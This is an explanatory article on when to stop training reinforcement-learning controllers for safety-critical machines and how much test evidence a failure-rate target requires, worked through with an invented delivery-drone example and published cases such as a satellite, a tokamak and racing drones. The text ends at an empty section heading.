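# Stopping the training of reinforcement-learning controllers at a deadline, and updating them in service

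## What a learned controller is and why its training is cut short

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions comes to favor the actions that score well. Engineers have begun to use it to make controllers, the components that repeatedly read a machine's sensors and set its motors, valves or wheels while it runs. A conventional controller is a formula that an engineer writes, with a few constants to tune, whereas a learned controller is usually a neural network with thousands of constants that are set by training.

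A few of these controllers run real equipment. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one adjusts two valves on a distillation column, which operators used to adjust by hand about every 15 minutes. It has been in routine service for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa. Another has turned a small satellite in orbit. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) also cite controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma for fusion research.

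Such cases are still uncommon where a failure could do harm. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned controllers often beat conventional ones in simulation but rarely reach production in safety-critical processes, and attributes this to the lack of a principled test of whether a controller is fit to release. Training does not supply that test. It usually stops because the time or computing budget has run out, and somebody then has to judge the controller as it stands.

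### How training works

The InnoCube satellite is a good worked example because *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly every setting used. The satellite weighs 4.2 kg and turns using three reaction wheels, flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite the other way. Once a second the controller reads the *state*, here 39 numbers that include the error in orientation, the rates of rotation, the wheel speeds and the local magnetic field. It then outputs an *action*, here one torque command for each wheel. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The controller is the policy as installed, with its sensors, outputs and timing.

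The designers write the *reward*, a score for each step. InnoCube's is large when the satellite points within about one degree of its target, moderate while it is closing in, and negative when it drifts away or spins fast. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position to a stopping condition; in the last round of training it lasted 100 one-second steps. The total reward from one episode is the *return*, and training tries to raise its average. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define the quantity to maximise as the average, over everything that might happen under the policy, of the sum

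$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and so on, each depending on the state and the action at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The satellite team set it to 0.95, so a reward one minute away weighed about 5 percent as much as an immediate one.

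Training is a loop. The computer runs the current policy for a batch of steps (2,000 in the satellite's last round), estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make those actions more probable. Then it collects a new batch with the altered policy. Some actions have to be partly random, because otherwise the program would never find anything better than what it already does. As a side effect, progress is uneven. In a standard exercise where a cart balances a pole, Schoellig and colleagues show that performance fluctuates heavily and can get worse for a while before it recovers. Teams therefore save *checkpoints*, copies of the policy at particular moments, so that they can go back to an earlier one.

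Nearly all of this training takes place in a *simulator*, where a crash does no damage. The last round of training for InnoCube ran for a billion one-second steps, or almost 32 years of satellite time. The drawback is the *simulator gap*, the difference between simulated and real behaviour. InnoCube's real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after power-up, which the simulation did not include. The controller worked despite this, perhaps partly because the team had varied the satellite's simulated moments of inertia by 15 percent either way during training, so that the policy could not rely on exact values.

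When training ends, the parameters stop changing. The result is a *frozen controller*, in this case a file of about 105 kB that the team sent to the satellite by radio. In the first test in orbit, on October 30, 2025, an earlier version of the policy brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds.

### Safety-critical use, and an invented drone

A system is safety-critical if some of its failures can lead to harm. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from an accident, which is the harm that results from not controlling the hazard well enough. For example, a canister of high-pressure gas is a hazard, and its bursting is an accident. They also point out that a wrong decision is not necessarily unsafe.

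Switching off a learned controller is safer in some systems than in others. InnoCube can tumble harmlessly because its solar panels still collect enough power, so its monitoring software simply disables a controller that goes wrong. Operators at the Yokkaichi plant can return to conventional control, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active while the learned controller ran. An aircraft on its final approach always needs a controller, so a simpler fallback has to take over if the learned one goes wrong.

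The following example and all its figures are invented. A company is building a delivery drone and wants a learned controller to land it. A dangerous failure is a landing that could injure someone, such as a touchdown outside the cleared pad or a fall from height. An aborted approach followed by a second try wastes battery but does not count as a dangerous failure.

| Quantity | Figure | What it comes to |
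|---|---|---|
| Development window | 12 weeks | 84 days |
| Simulated landings | 200,000 a day | 16.8 million in the window |
| Real test landings | 300 a week | 3,600 in the window |
| Planned fleet | 1,000 landings a day | 365,000 a year |
| Target | at most 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 landings | on average one every 100 days across the fleet |

Safety engineers call each landing a *demand*, an occasion on which the controller must work. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance of a dangerous failure on one randomly drawn landing, and the target caps it at 0.00001. The 16.8 million simulated landings assume that the simulator runs continuously, and they must cover both training and testing. The 3,600 real landings would contain 0.036 dangerous failures on average if the controller exactly met its target, so the test pilots would most likely see none, even if the controller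 were five times worse.

The target is strict by the standards of the research literature. Jang and colleagues allow a failure probability of up to 5 percent, which is 5,000 times looser, although they define failure as a low score for rule violations, tail risk and recovery time, which can be much milder than a crash. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) allows the simulated vehicle in its worked example to hit an obstacle on one mission in ten.

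### Why training has no natural end

During training, the drone team would see the average return climb, fluctuate and level off. It can level off before the policy has learned to handle rare failures, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a safe landing earns 10 points and a dangerous failure loses 10. (*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses these amounts for reaching the goal and for a collision in a simulated navigation task.) If the policy fails with probability $p$, the expected return is $10 - 20p$. A policy that fails once in 1,000 landings averages 9.98, and one that meets the target averages 9.9998. The second policy fails a hundred times less often, but the curve is only 0.02 higher. Return also varies from landing to landing with wind and approach angle. If that variation has a standard deviation of only one point,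 an average over 1,000 landings is uncertain by about 0.03, which is more than the improvement.

A harsher penalty widens the gap between the two policies' averages, but it also makes those averages noisier. With a penalty of 1,000 points for a dangerous failure, the gap grows to about one point, and the uncertainty in the worse policy's average over 1,000 landings is also about one point. Averaging over a full day of 200,000 simulated landings would separate the policies. By then, however, one policy would have crashed about 200 times and the other about twice, so the team could just count crashes instead.

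The scarcity of failures also limits learning. When a policy is near the target, the algorithm has about two failures a day to learn from, among 200,000 successful landings. Failures that depend on something missing from the simulator never occur in simulation, so the algorithm cannot learn from them there.

Overall averages can also miss problems at a much coarser scale, as in Imrie and colleagues' tests of a vehicle. The vehicle had to reach the goal in at least 60 percent of missions and spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. Over 500 random starts, the trained policy reached the goal 60.8 percent of the time and averaged 15.5 timesteps in the zones. When the testers started it 250 times close to the obstacle, it reached the goal 57.6 percent of the time and averaged 23.5 timesteps in the zones. Chance alone could explain the lower success rate in a sample of that size, but the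 increase in unsafe time looks more substantial, and the overall averages did not reveal it.

Some algorithms have been proved to converge to the best possible policy, but only under strict conditions. The classical proof for Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state, requires the program to try each of those actions infinitely many times. Behdin and colleagues note that the standard proofs, both for methods that estimate values and for methods that adjust the policy directly, depend on the *Markov property*, which requires the current state to contain everything that bears on what happens next. The usual framework also assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed and that the learner can return to earlier situations. A drone does not meet all of these conditions, because its rotors wear and it has no sensor that measures a gust before it arrives.

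The sample sizes are just as unattainable. Dividing the range of each of InnoCube's 39 inputs into halves gives $2^{39}$ combinations, about 550 billion. A billion training steps could cover at most 0.2 percent of them. Many of the combinations are physically impossible, but halves are also far too coarse for control. Even a converged policy would be the best only for the reward and simulator it trained on, and it could still fail more often than the target allows.

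Behdin and colleagues give the exception of a checkers program that has nothing left to learn because it has provably solved the game. A controller learning to land in a backyard does not reach that point.

### What ends it instead

In published work, training usually ends after a number of steps or episodes chosen beforehand, which is in effect a computing budget. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* reports two million steps for each of five configurations. Djebko and colleagues used 500 million steps for the satellite's earlier policy and doubled that for the final one. Imrie and colleagues' example team starts with 500 episodes "based on prior experience", then decides whether to train further by looking at collisions, successes and time in unsafe zones. This is better practice, though the starting figure is still a guess.

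Engineering deadlines also limit training. A launch or certification review requires evidence about one particular version of the controller, so that version must be ready early enough to test. Training therefore has to end some weeks before the deadline, and each extra week of training leaves one week less for testing.

Time on real equipment can be even scarcer. Ground contact with InnoCube lasted at most about 12 minutes per pass. Once the satellite could run command lists unattended, safety and power constraints limited each experiment to 15 minutes, enough for seven manoeuvres. The limit for the drone is the 300 landings a week, which more computers would not raise.

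### Three courses after release

The operator can leave the controller frozen. There is then only one version to test, and the test results apply for as long as its surroundings resemble those in the tests. Behdin and colleagues expect that resemblance to fade as hardware ages and as seasons and goals change. The distillation column is a partial counterexample. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller worked through outside temperature changes of about 40°C, and that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. This is the supplier's own account of a process chosen for its suitability, but it suggests that the rate of decay varies greatly between installations.

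Alternatively, the operator can replace the controller from time to time with a retrained version. InnoCube's team did this almost at once, because after launch the satellite's operators tightened the safety limits so that any rotation faster than 20 degrees a second would shut the controller off. The existing policy had trained without a speed limit and might exceed this one on large turns, so the team added a penalty for fast rotation, trained for the further billion steps on the ground and sent up a new file. Each replacement is also a frozen controller and needs its own testing, because the update may introduce a *regression*, which is a new fault or a loss of skill.

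The third course is to let the controller keep learning in service, which researchers call *continual learning*. *Real-DRL* (Mao, 2025) tries this on a real four-legged robot. One component learns while the robot moves, and a second, built from a physics model, intervenes to keep the robot safe and gives the first something to learn from. The distinction between continual learning and retraining is unclear. The code editor Cursor updates its suggestion model about every two hours from users' responses, and Behdin and colleagues count that as continual learning. For a safety-critical controller, it probably matters more whether anyone tests a fixed version before it acts than which term applies.

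Behdin and colleagues argue that continual learning should be the default wherever a reward signal remains available after release. They consider the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly and list its failure modes, and reply that fixed policies either degrade or need human intervention, which has its own risks. This shows that freezing a policy has drawbacks, but not that continual learning has smaller ones. Their two examples of commercial success are Cursor and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders, where a bad update means a poor suggestion or a longer wait. For higher-stakes systems, Bragg and Habli note that a traditional safety argument relies on predictions about how the system will behave, and a program that learns may later make different decisions.

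Behdin and colleagues restrict their case to systems with a trustworthy reward signal in service. Such a signal is also hard to get for the drone, because at the target rate the whole fleet would have only one dangerous failure every 100 days. A controller that learned from those failures alone would have almost no data. Hard touchdowns and near misses are more frequent and could be used instead, provided that a policy that avoids them also avoids dangerous failures.

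## How much evidence a failure-rate target demands

A failure-rate target starts as a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the drone company could accept one injury in 1,000 days of operation, and estimates that one dangerous failure in ten would injure somebody. It can then allow one dangerous failure every 100 days, or 0.01 a day. Dividing by the fleet's 1,000 landings a day gives the target:

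$$\text{probability of failure on demand}=\frac{0.01}{1{,}000}=0.00001$$

The target failure rate depends on the number of landings as much as on how many injuries the company accepts. If the fleet grew to 10,000 landings a day and the company still accepted only one injury in 1,000 days, the controller would have to fail one-tenth as often per landing, even though each landing would be the same as before.

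Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a probability of failure per demand for equipment that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For equipment that controls a dangerous process all the time, they prefer a rate of failures over time. The drone's landing controller works only during landings, so a probability of failure per landing suits it.

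### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) includes its history. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde took the risk of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours. It attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for accidents of that kind. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour).

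The FAA still uses this figure for failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system failing at this rate would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so they don't consider the requirement unreasonable.

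Manufacturers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of similar components. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely instead on *development assurance*, a process of writing requirements and checking the design against them. The process is stricter where a failure would do more harm, but it does not yield a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a warning to this effect from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Western aviation regulators choose not to require a statistical demonstration for design faults.

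Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explains how the development process can still support a claim about failures. Careful development gives confidence that faults are rare, and if faults are rare, failures should be too. This reasoning is harder to apply to neural networks, because machine learning rules out most established assurance methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that operational evidence therefore matters even more for such systems.

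### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the controller fails dangerously with probability $p$ on each landing, and that one landing's outcome has no influence on the next. The chance of $n$ landings without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This chance falls to 5 percent when $np$ is about 3. So if the true failure probability were above $3/n$, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of $n$ landings without a failure. After such a run, statisticians say they have 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below $3/n$. The probability that the controller meets the target also depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

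Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent increases the required number of landings without a failure from about $3/p$ to about $4.6/p$. If one failure occurs during the test, 95 percent confidence requires about $4.7/p$ landings in total.

The drone's target is 0.00001, so the team needs 300,000 landings without a dangerous failure.

| Where the landings happen | Rate | Time for 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
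| Simulator | 200,000 a day | 1.5 days |
| Field tests | 300 a week | 1,000 weeks, about 19 years |
| Fleet in service | 1,000 a day | 300 days |

The simulator is the only quick option, and methods that deliberately search for failures can further reduce the number of runs. But the bound then applies only to simulated landings and doesn't cover failures that the simulator can't produce. Collecting the evidence from the fleet puts the public at risk. A controller that exactly met the target would average three dangerous failures in those 300 days.

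The field tests are the most realistic evidence available before release, but there are too few of them to show that the failure rate meets the target. Even if all 3,600 landings in the 12-week window go well, the team can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability is below 3/3,600, or about 0.083 percent. Across the fleet, a failure probability at that limit would mean one dangerous failure every 1.2 days, about 83 times the target rate.

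The same arithmetic makes "99.9 percent success in validation" a poor result. If the remaining 0.1 percent are dangerous failures, the fleet would have one a day, or 365 a year, while the target allows fewer than four a year. The true rate could easily be higher, because one failure in 1,000 trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of 0.47 percent, or nearly five failures a day. Even 1,000 trials without a failure would be compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent.

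A controller also has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing the test. One that fails on average once in 100,000 landings has a 5 percent chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. With half that failure rate, the chance is 22 percent, and with a tenth of it, 74 percent.

### When the bound applies

The calculation assumes that every landing tests the same controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states, for road vehicles, that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. If the drone team retrains or repairs the controller after 200,000 clean landings, the simple count restarts from zero, although Bayesian methods can sometimes carry part of the earlier evidence over to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system,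 and that only a long run without failures afterwards seems able to give confidence in a fix.

The test landings must also resemble those in service. Field tests done only on calm mornings provide little evidence about the failure rate on gusty afternoons, however many tests there are. The landings should also be independent, which is only roughly true if 50 of them are on the same pad in the same weather.

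Finally, somebody has to recognise each dangerous failure and record it properly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies what happens when the records are too coarse. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not show which occurred. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on such records can still be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor makes cautious assumptions to compensate. The drone's log should at least distinguish an aborted approach from a touchdown outside the pad.

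### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

The bound requires three billion hours without a failure for the aviation figure, which is about 340,000 years for a single test system. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes a similar calculation for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

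They then consider two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the trend in the failure rate as engineers find and fix bugs. In an experiment they cite, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last such bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

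Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at much more ordinary levels of reliability. In tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold.

The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Each version is then easy enough to test separately, and the rate of joint failures can be calculated by multiplying. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict.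 Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Testing can't establish independence at the levels that matter either, because a coincidence that occurs once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing. Three landing policies trained in the same simulator would probably have this problem too, since none of them would have trained on the conditions that the simulator leaves out.

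Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Such a system could be shown to be extremely reliable in a feasible period. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, they calculate that testing would take 1.32 years. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually classed as real-time. The same reasoning applies to the drone if the team treats a whole landing as one test. That is why 1.5 days of simulation are enough in theory, although whether the result means anything depends on the simulator.

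Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by considering an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for some period without failing. Under their model of that ignorance, the system has a 50:50 chance of running at least as long again without failing. For the drone, 3,600 clean field landings would give even odds of another 3,600 without a dangerous failure, and the fleet would make that many landings in under four days. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

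Airliners have flown for decades on software that nobody validated in this way, and the FAA argues that experience in service has shown its approach to be acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini agree that some complex products, such as telephone switches, have turned out to be extremely reliable, but their argument is about what anyone can know before release. The aviation record is good evidence for new software built by similar methods and with similar safeguards. A neural network that learned by trial and error doesn't resemble that software much, so the record provides much less evidence about it.

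### Starting with a prior belief

The same problem arises for self-driving cars, at a less extreme level. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that the cars were no worse than the average driver would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence on deaths and injuries.

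Their method ignores everything that engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that knowledge using *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. The difficulty is that a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has good reasons for all of those numbers. The conservative version asks for much less. For the drone it would go as follows:

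1. The assessor makes one statement that they are willing to defend. Say they are 90 percent confident, before any field test, that the controller fails at most once in a million landings. This is ten times better than the target.
2. Many different priors agree with this statement. The method picks the one that will give the least confidence after the test. Here it puts 90 percent of the belief on exactly one failure in a million, and the other 10 percent on a rate just above one in 100,000. A controller with that second rate misses the target by as little as possible, so a clean test is very bad at exposing it.
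3. After $n$ clean landings, the assessor weights each of the two possibilities by how well it predicted them. The confidence that the controller meets its target is then

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-6})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-6})^n+0.1\,(1-10^{-5})^n}$$

This method reaches 95 percent confidence after about 83,000 landings, compared with 300,000 for the classical method. If the assessor had started only 10 percent confident, reaching 95 percent would take about 571,000 landings.

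Zhao and colleagues' figures for cars follow the same pattern. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95 percent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent confident needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. The two kinds of 95 percent confidence mean different things, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but people use both to make the same decision.

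### Does the prior do all the work?

An obvious and serious objection is that the reduction in testing comes from the assessor's opinion. For the drone, the formula gives a confidence of 90 percent before the first field landing and 90.3 percent after all 3,600. Twelve weeks of flawless field testing raised the confidence by only 0.3 percentage points, so the final figure depends almost entirely on where the original 90 percent came from.

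Experts' confidence in software has sometimes been misplaced. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and verification. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify much confidence either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of another success is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight would give a 90 percent chance of success on the ninth project, if that project was like the others.

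Defenders of the method reply that people hold a prior belief whether or not they state it. Nobody puts a vehicle on a public road without believing that it is reasonably safe, and conservative inference requires them to state that belief so that others can challenge it. The method then uses the worst case consistent with what they stated. It also limits what they can claim, because no amount of failure-free testing will support a failure rate better than the one in their original statement. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simulation, or on the verification of simpler safety subsystems that don't use machine learning.

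This is a good answer to the objection that the method hides its assumptions, but the assumptions could still be false. The drone team would still have to justify choosing 90 percent rather than 60 percent. A simulator run without failures would help, but only to the extent that the team can show that the simulator behaves like the real world.

Field tests contribute more than the 0.3 points suggest, because they quickly rule out gross faults. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the expert can only claim a failure probability of about 1 percent for the next demand. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.057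 percent, close to the expert's original 0.05 percent. A handful of realistic tests would expose a fault like Ariane 5's, leaving the rare faults that the target concerns.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use the same kind of reasoning to support a more modest claim, that a fleet will probably have no accident over a limited period. They then use this claim to decide how fast the fleet can grow.

### Asking less of the controller

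Butler and Finelli end with two unappealing options, which are to lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up on measuring whether software meets it. Aviation mostly gave up on measurement for software, while the British nuclear industry lowered the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite the nuclear industry's guideline that nobody may assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needs greater reliability must get it from separate protection.

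Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this worked at the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The original requirement for its software-based main protection system was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and an extensive analysis of the code, and statistical tests supported it only after the reactor had its licence.

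The drone team could do something similar. If a simple fallback controller rescued 99 of every 100 landings that the learned controller would have dangerously failed, the learned controller could fail once in 1,000 landings and the drone would still meet its target. Testing for that takes 3,000 landings without a failure, or ten weeks in the field, which fits in the window.

However, the team also needs evidence for the 99 percent figure, which has to hold for the landings that the learned controller gets wrong. Those may well be difficult for the fallback too. By the same bound, the fallback would have to rescue every one of about 300 such landings. A field test without failures includes no such landings, so they would have to come from simulation or deliberately introduced faults.

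## Dividing a fixed schedule between training and testing

If the drone team spends ten of its 12 weeks on field landings with a single version, it has two weeks to build a simulator, design a reward, train a policy and check it, which is very little time. A more realistic division, also invented, freezes the controller halfway through.

| Weeks | Work | Simulated landings | Field landings |
|---|---|---|---|
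| 1–2 | Build and check the simulator, write the test plans | few | 600, with a conventional controller, to measure the drone |
| 3–5 | Design the reward, tune settings, train | 4.2 million | 900, with early versions |
| 6 | Test internally, choose a version and freeze it | 1.4 million | 300 |
| 7–12 | Independent verification | up to 8.4 million | 1,800 |

Spending more time on training leaves fewer landings for testing, which makes the fallback controller harder to justify. If all 1,800 landings in the last six weeks go well, the team can be 95 percent confident that the trained controller fails less than once in 600 landings, instead of once in 1,000. The fallback then has to rescue 99.4 percent of the failures rather than 99 percent, and showing that takes about 500 successful rescues in a row, up from 300.

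### Where the first six weeks go

The simulator comes first because all the training depends on it. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that beat three human champions. The team's simulator included the battery and the motor electronics, and predicted individual motor commands to within 1 percent. It still needed correction, so the team flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position, then added the measured errors to the simulator and trained further. A second round of corrections made almost no difference.

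A simulator can predict some measures well and others poorly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less reliable. The simulator left out errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. Similarly, a delivery-drone team whose simulator matches real average touchdown speeds could be wrong to assume that its simulated failure rate is also right.

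Designing the reward takes experiments, some of them on hardware. One early MonoRace policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated. The team tried one penalty for low commands and another for abrupt changes, and came to rely mainly on the second.

It is also hard to predict which reward will work. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained policies to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. On the easy task of holding the plasma in a fixed shape, a stricter reward for accuracy cut the average shape error in simulation from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. On the harder task of changing its shape, a stricter reward raised the error from 1.1 cm to 4.5 cm. Early attempts earned so little reward that the algorithm got little indication of how to improve.

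That 4.5 cm is an average over five training runs, with a margin of error of 3.3 cm. The runs differed in their *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. Two runs with identical settings and different seeds can produce very different controllers, so a single run is weak evidence for or against a particular reward or setting, such as the size of the network, the learning rate or the amount of random variation in the simulator.

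Hardware trials also take preparation. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) devotes a section to fitting a learned controller into the existing control system of a second tokamak. Equipment also breaks. Any impact or repair could shift the MonoRace drone's camera, and the team then had to fly a cautious policy around the track and recalibrate. On ten recorded flights, interference from a badly placed cable corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images. The delivery drone's figure of 300 landings a week is assumed to allow for such interruptions already.

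### Why late changes are expensive

A change to the reward or simulator makes much of the earlier training obsolete. The policy has adapted to the old reward or physics, and so have the estimates of future reward that the algorithm uses to judge actions. Tracey and colleagues tried tightening the reward gradually during training and saw no significant improvement. They suspect that the estimates could not adapt quickly enough to the changing reward.

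The researchers got better results by completing training with the ordinary reward and then continuing with a stricter one. This cut the error in positioning one feature of the plasma's magnetic field by 57 percent. Training therefore doesn't always have to restart from scratch, but testing does, because the result is a different controller.

For the drone, suppose a landing takes 1,000 control steps and a training run takes 500,000 landings, or 500 million steps. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) uses runs of this length for racing drones and reports that longer ones did not significantly improve performance on unfamiliar tracks. At 200,000 landings a day, a run takes 2.5 days, so eight runs fit into three weeks. The team might use five to try rewards and settings, and three to train the best combination with different seeds. If somebody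 then finds a mistake in the simulator's model of gusts, repeating the last three runs takes 7.5 days.

Any extra days of training will probably come out of verification, because the deadline is fixed and verification is the only work left. Verification is also easier to cut than training, since a half-trained controller visibly lands badly while a half-tested one looks the same as one that has been fully tested.

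Verification can run out of time even when it starts on schedule. Suppose the testers find a fault at the end of week 8, and the team takes a week to fix it and retrain. The count of clean landings restarts, and there is time for only 900 more. Those would support a claim of one failure in 300 landings, and the fallback would need about 1,000 rescues without a miss. The team would be under some pressure to call the fault minor.

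### What published controllers took

The training budgets below are for controllers that reached real hardware. InnoCube is the satellite described earlier.

| Controller | Training | Trials on hardware | Still imperfect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak, 2023 | about 40 hours for one task, later cut to 10 | 4 new plasma discharges | control lost in one discharge, after 0.58 seconds | Tracey and colleagues |
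| Swift racing drone, 2023 | 100 million steps in 50 minutes, then 20 million more | 25 races, of which it won 15 | 4 losses from hitting a gate, 4 from hitting the opponent | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| MonoRace racing drone, April 2025 | several policies retrained during the competition | 43 flights by the most reliable policy, 88.4% successful | could not detect other drones | Bahnam and colleagues |
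| InnoCube satellite, October 2025 | 500 million steps, then 1 billion for the next version | sessions of up to 15 minutes in orbit | simulator lacked the wheels' delay after power-up | Djebko and colleagues |
| Racing drone for unfamiliar tracks, 2026 | 500 million steps in 2 hours, or 18 hours using camera images | six laps on real tracks | version without camera input needed external motion capture | *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* |

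A single training run took less than a day for the drones whose training times were reported. The schedule has to allow for many runs and all the work around them.

The hardware trials are far too few to support a safety claim, and none of these teams set out to make one. Even 43 flights without a failure would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps in their 43 flights to development or hardware problems, so the policy may have been better than its record. But a delivery drone that falls because of a hardware problem can still hurt someone. The policy that won the main time trial was faster and completed five of its seven flights, which is a sensible choice in a race where only the fastest time counts.

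The tokamak results suggest when more training stops being useful. In simulation, a stricter reward reduced the error in the plasma's shape from 0.35 cm to 0.18 cm. On the real machine, the policy trained with the stricter reward had a larger error than the other policy, 0.86 cm against 0.70 cm. Each policy was compared on only one discharge, and an unusually high electrical resistance in the plasma may explain the difference. Tracey and colleagues still concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the simulated error further, and that effort should now go into narrowing the gap between the simulator and the real machine.

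### Writing the plans before training

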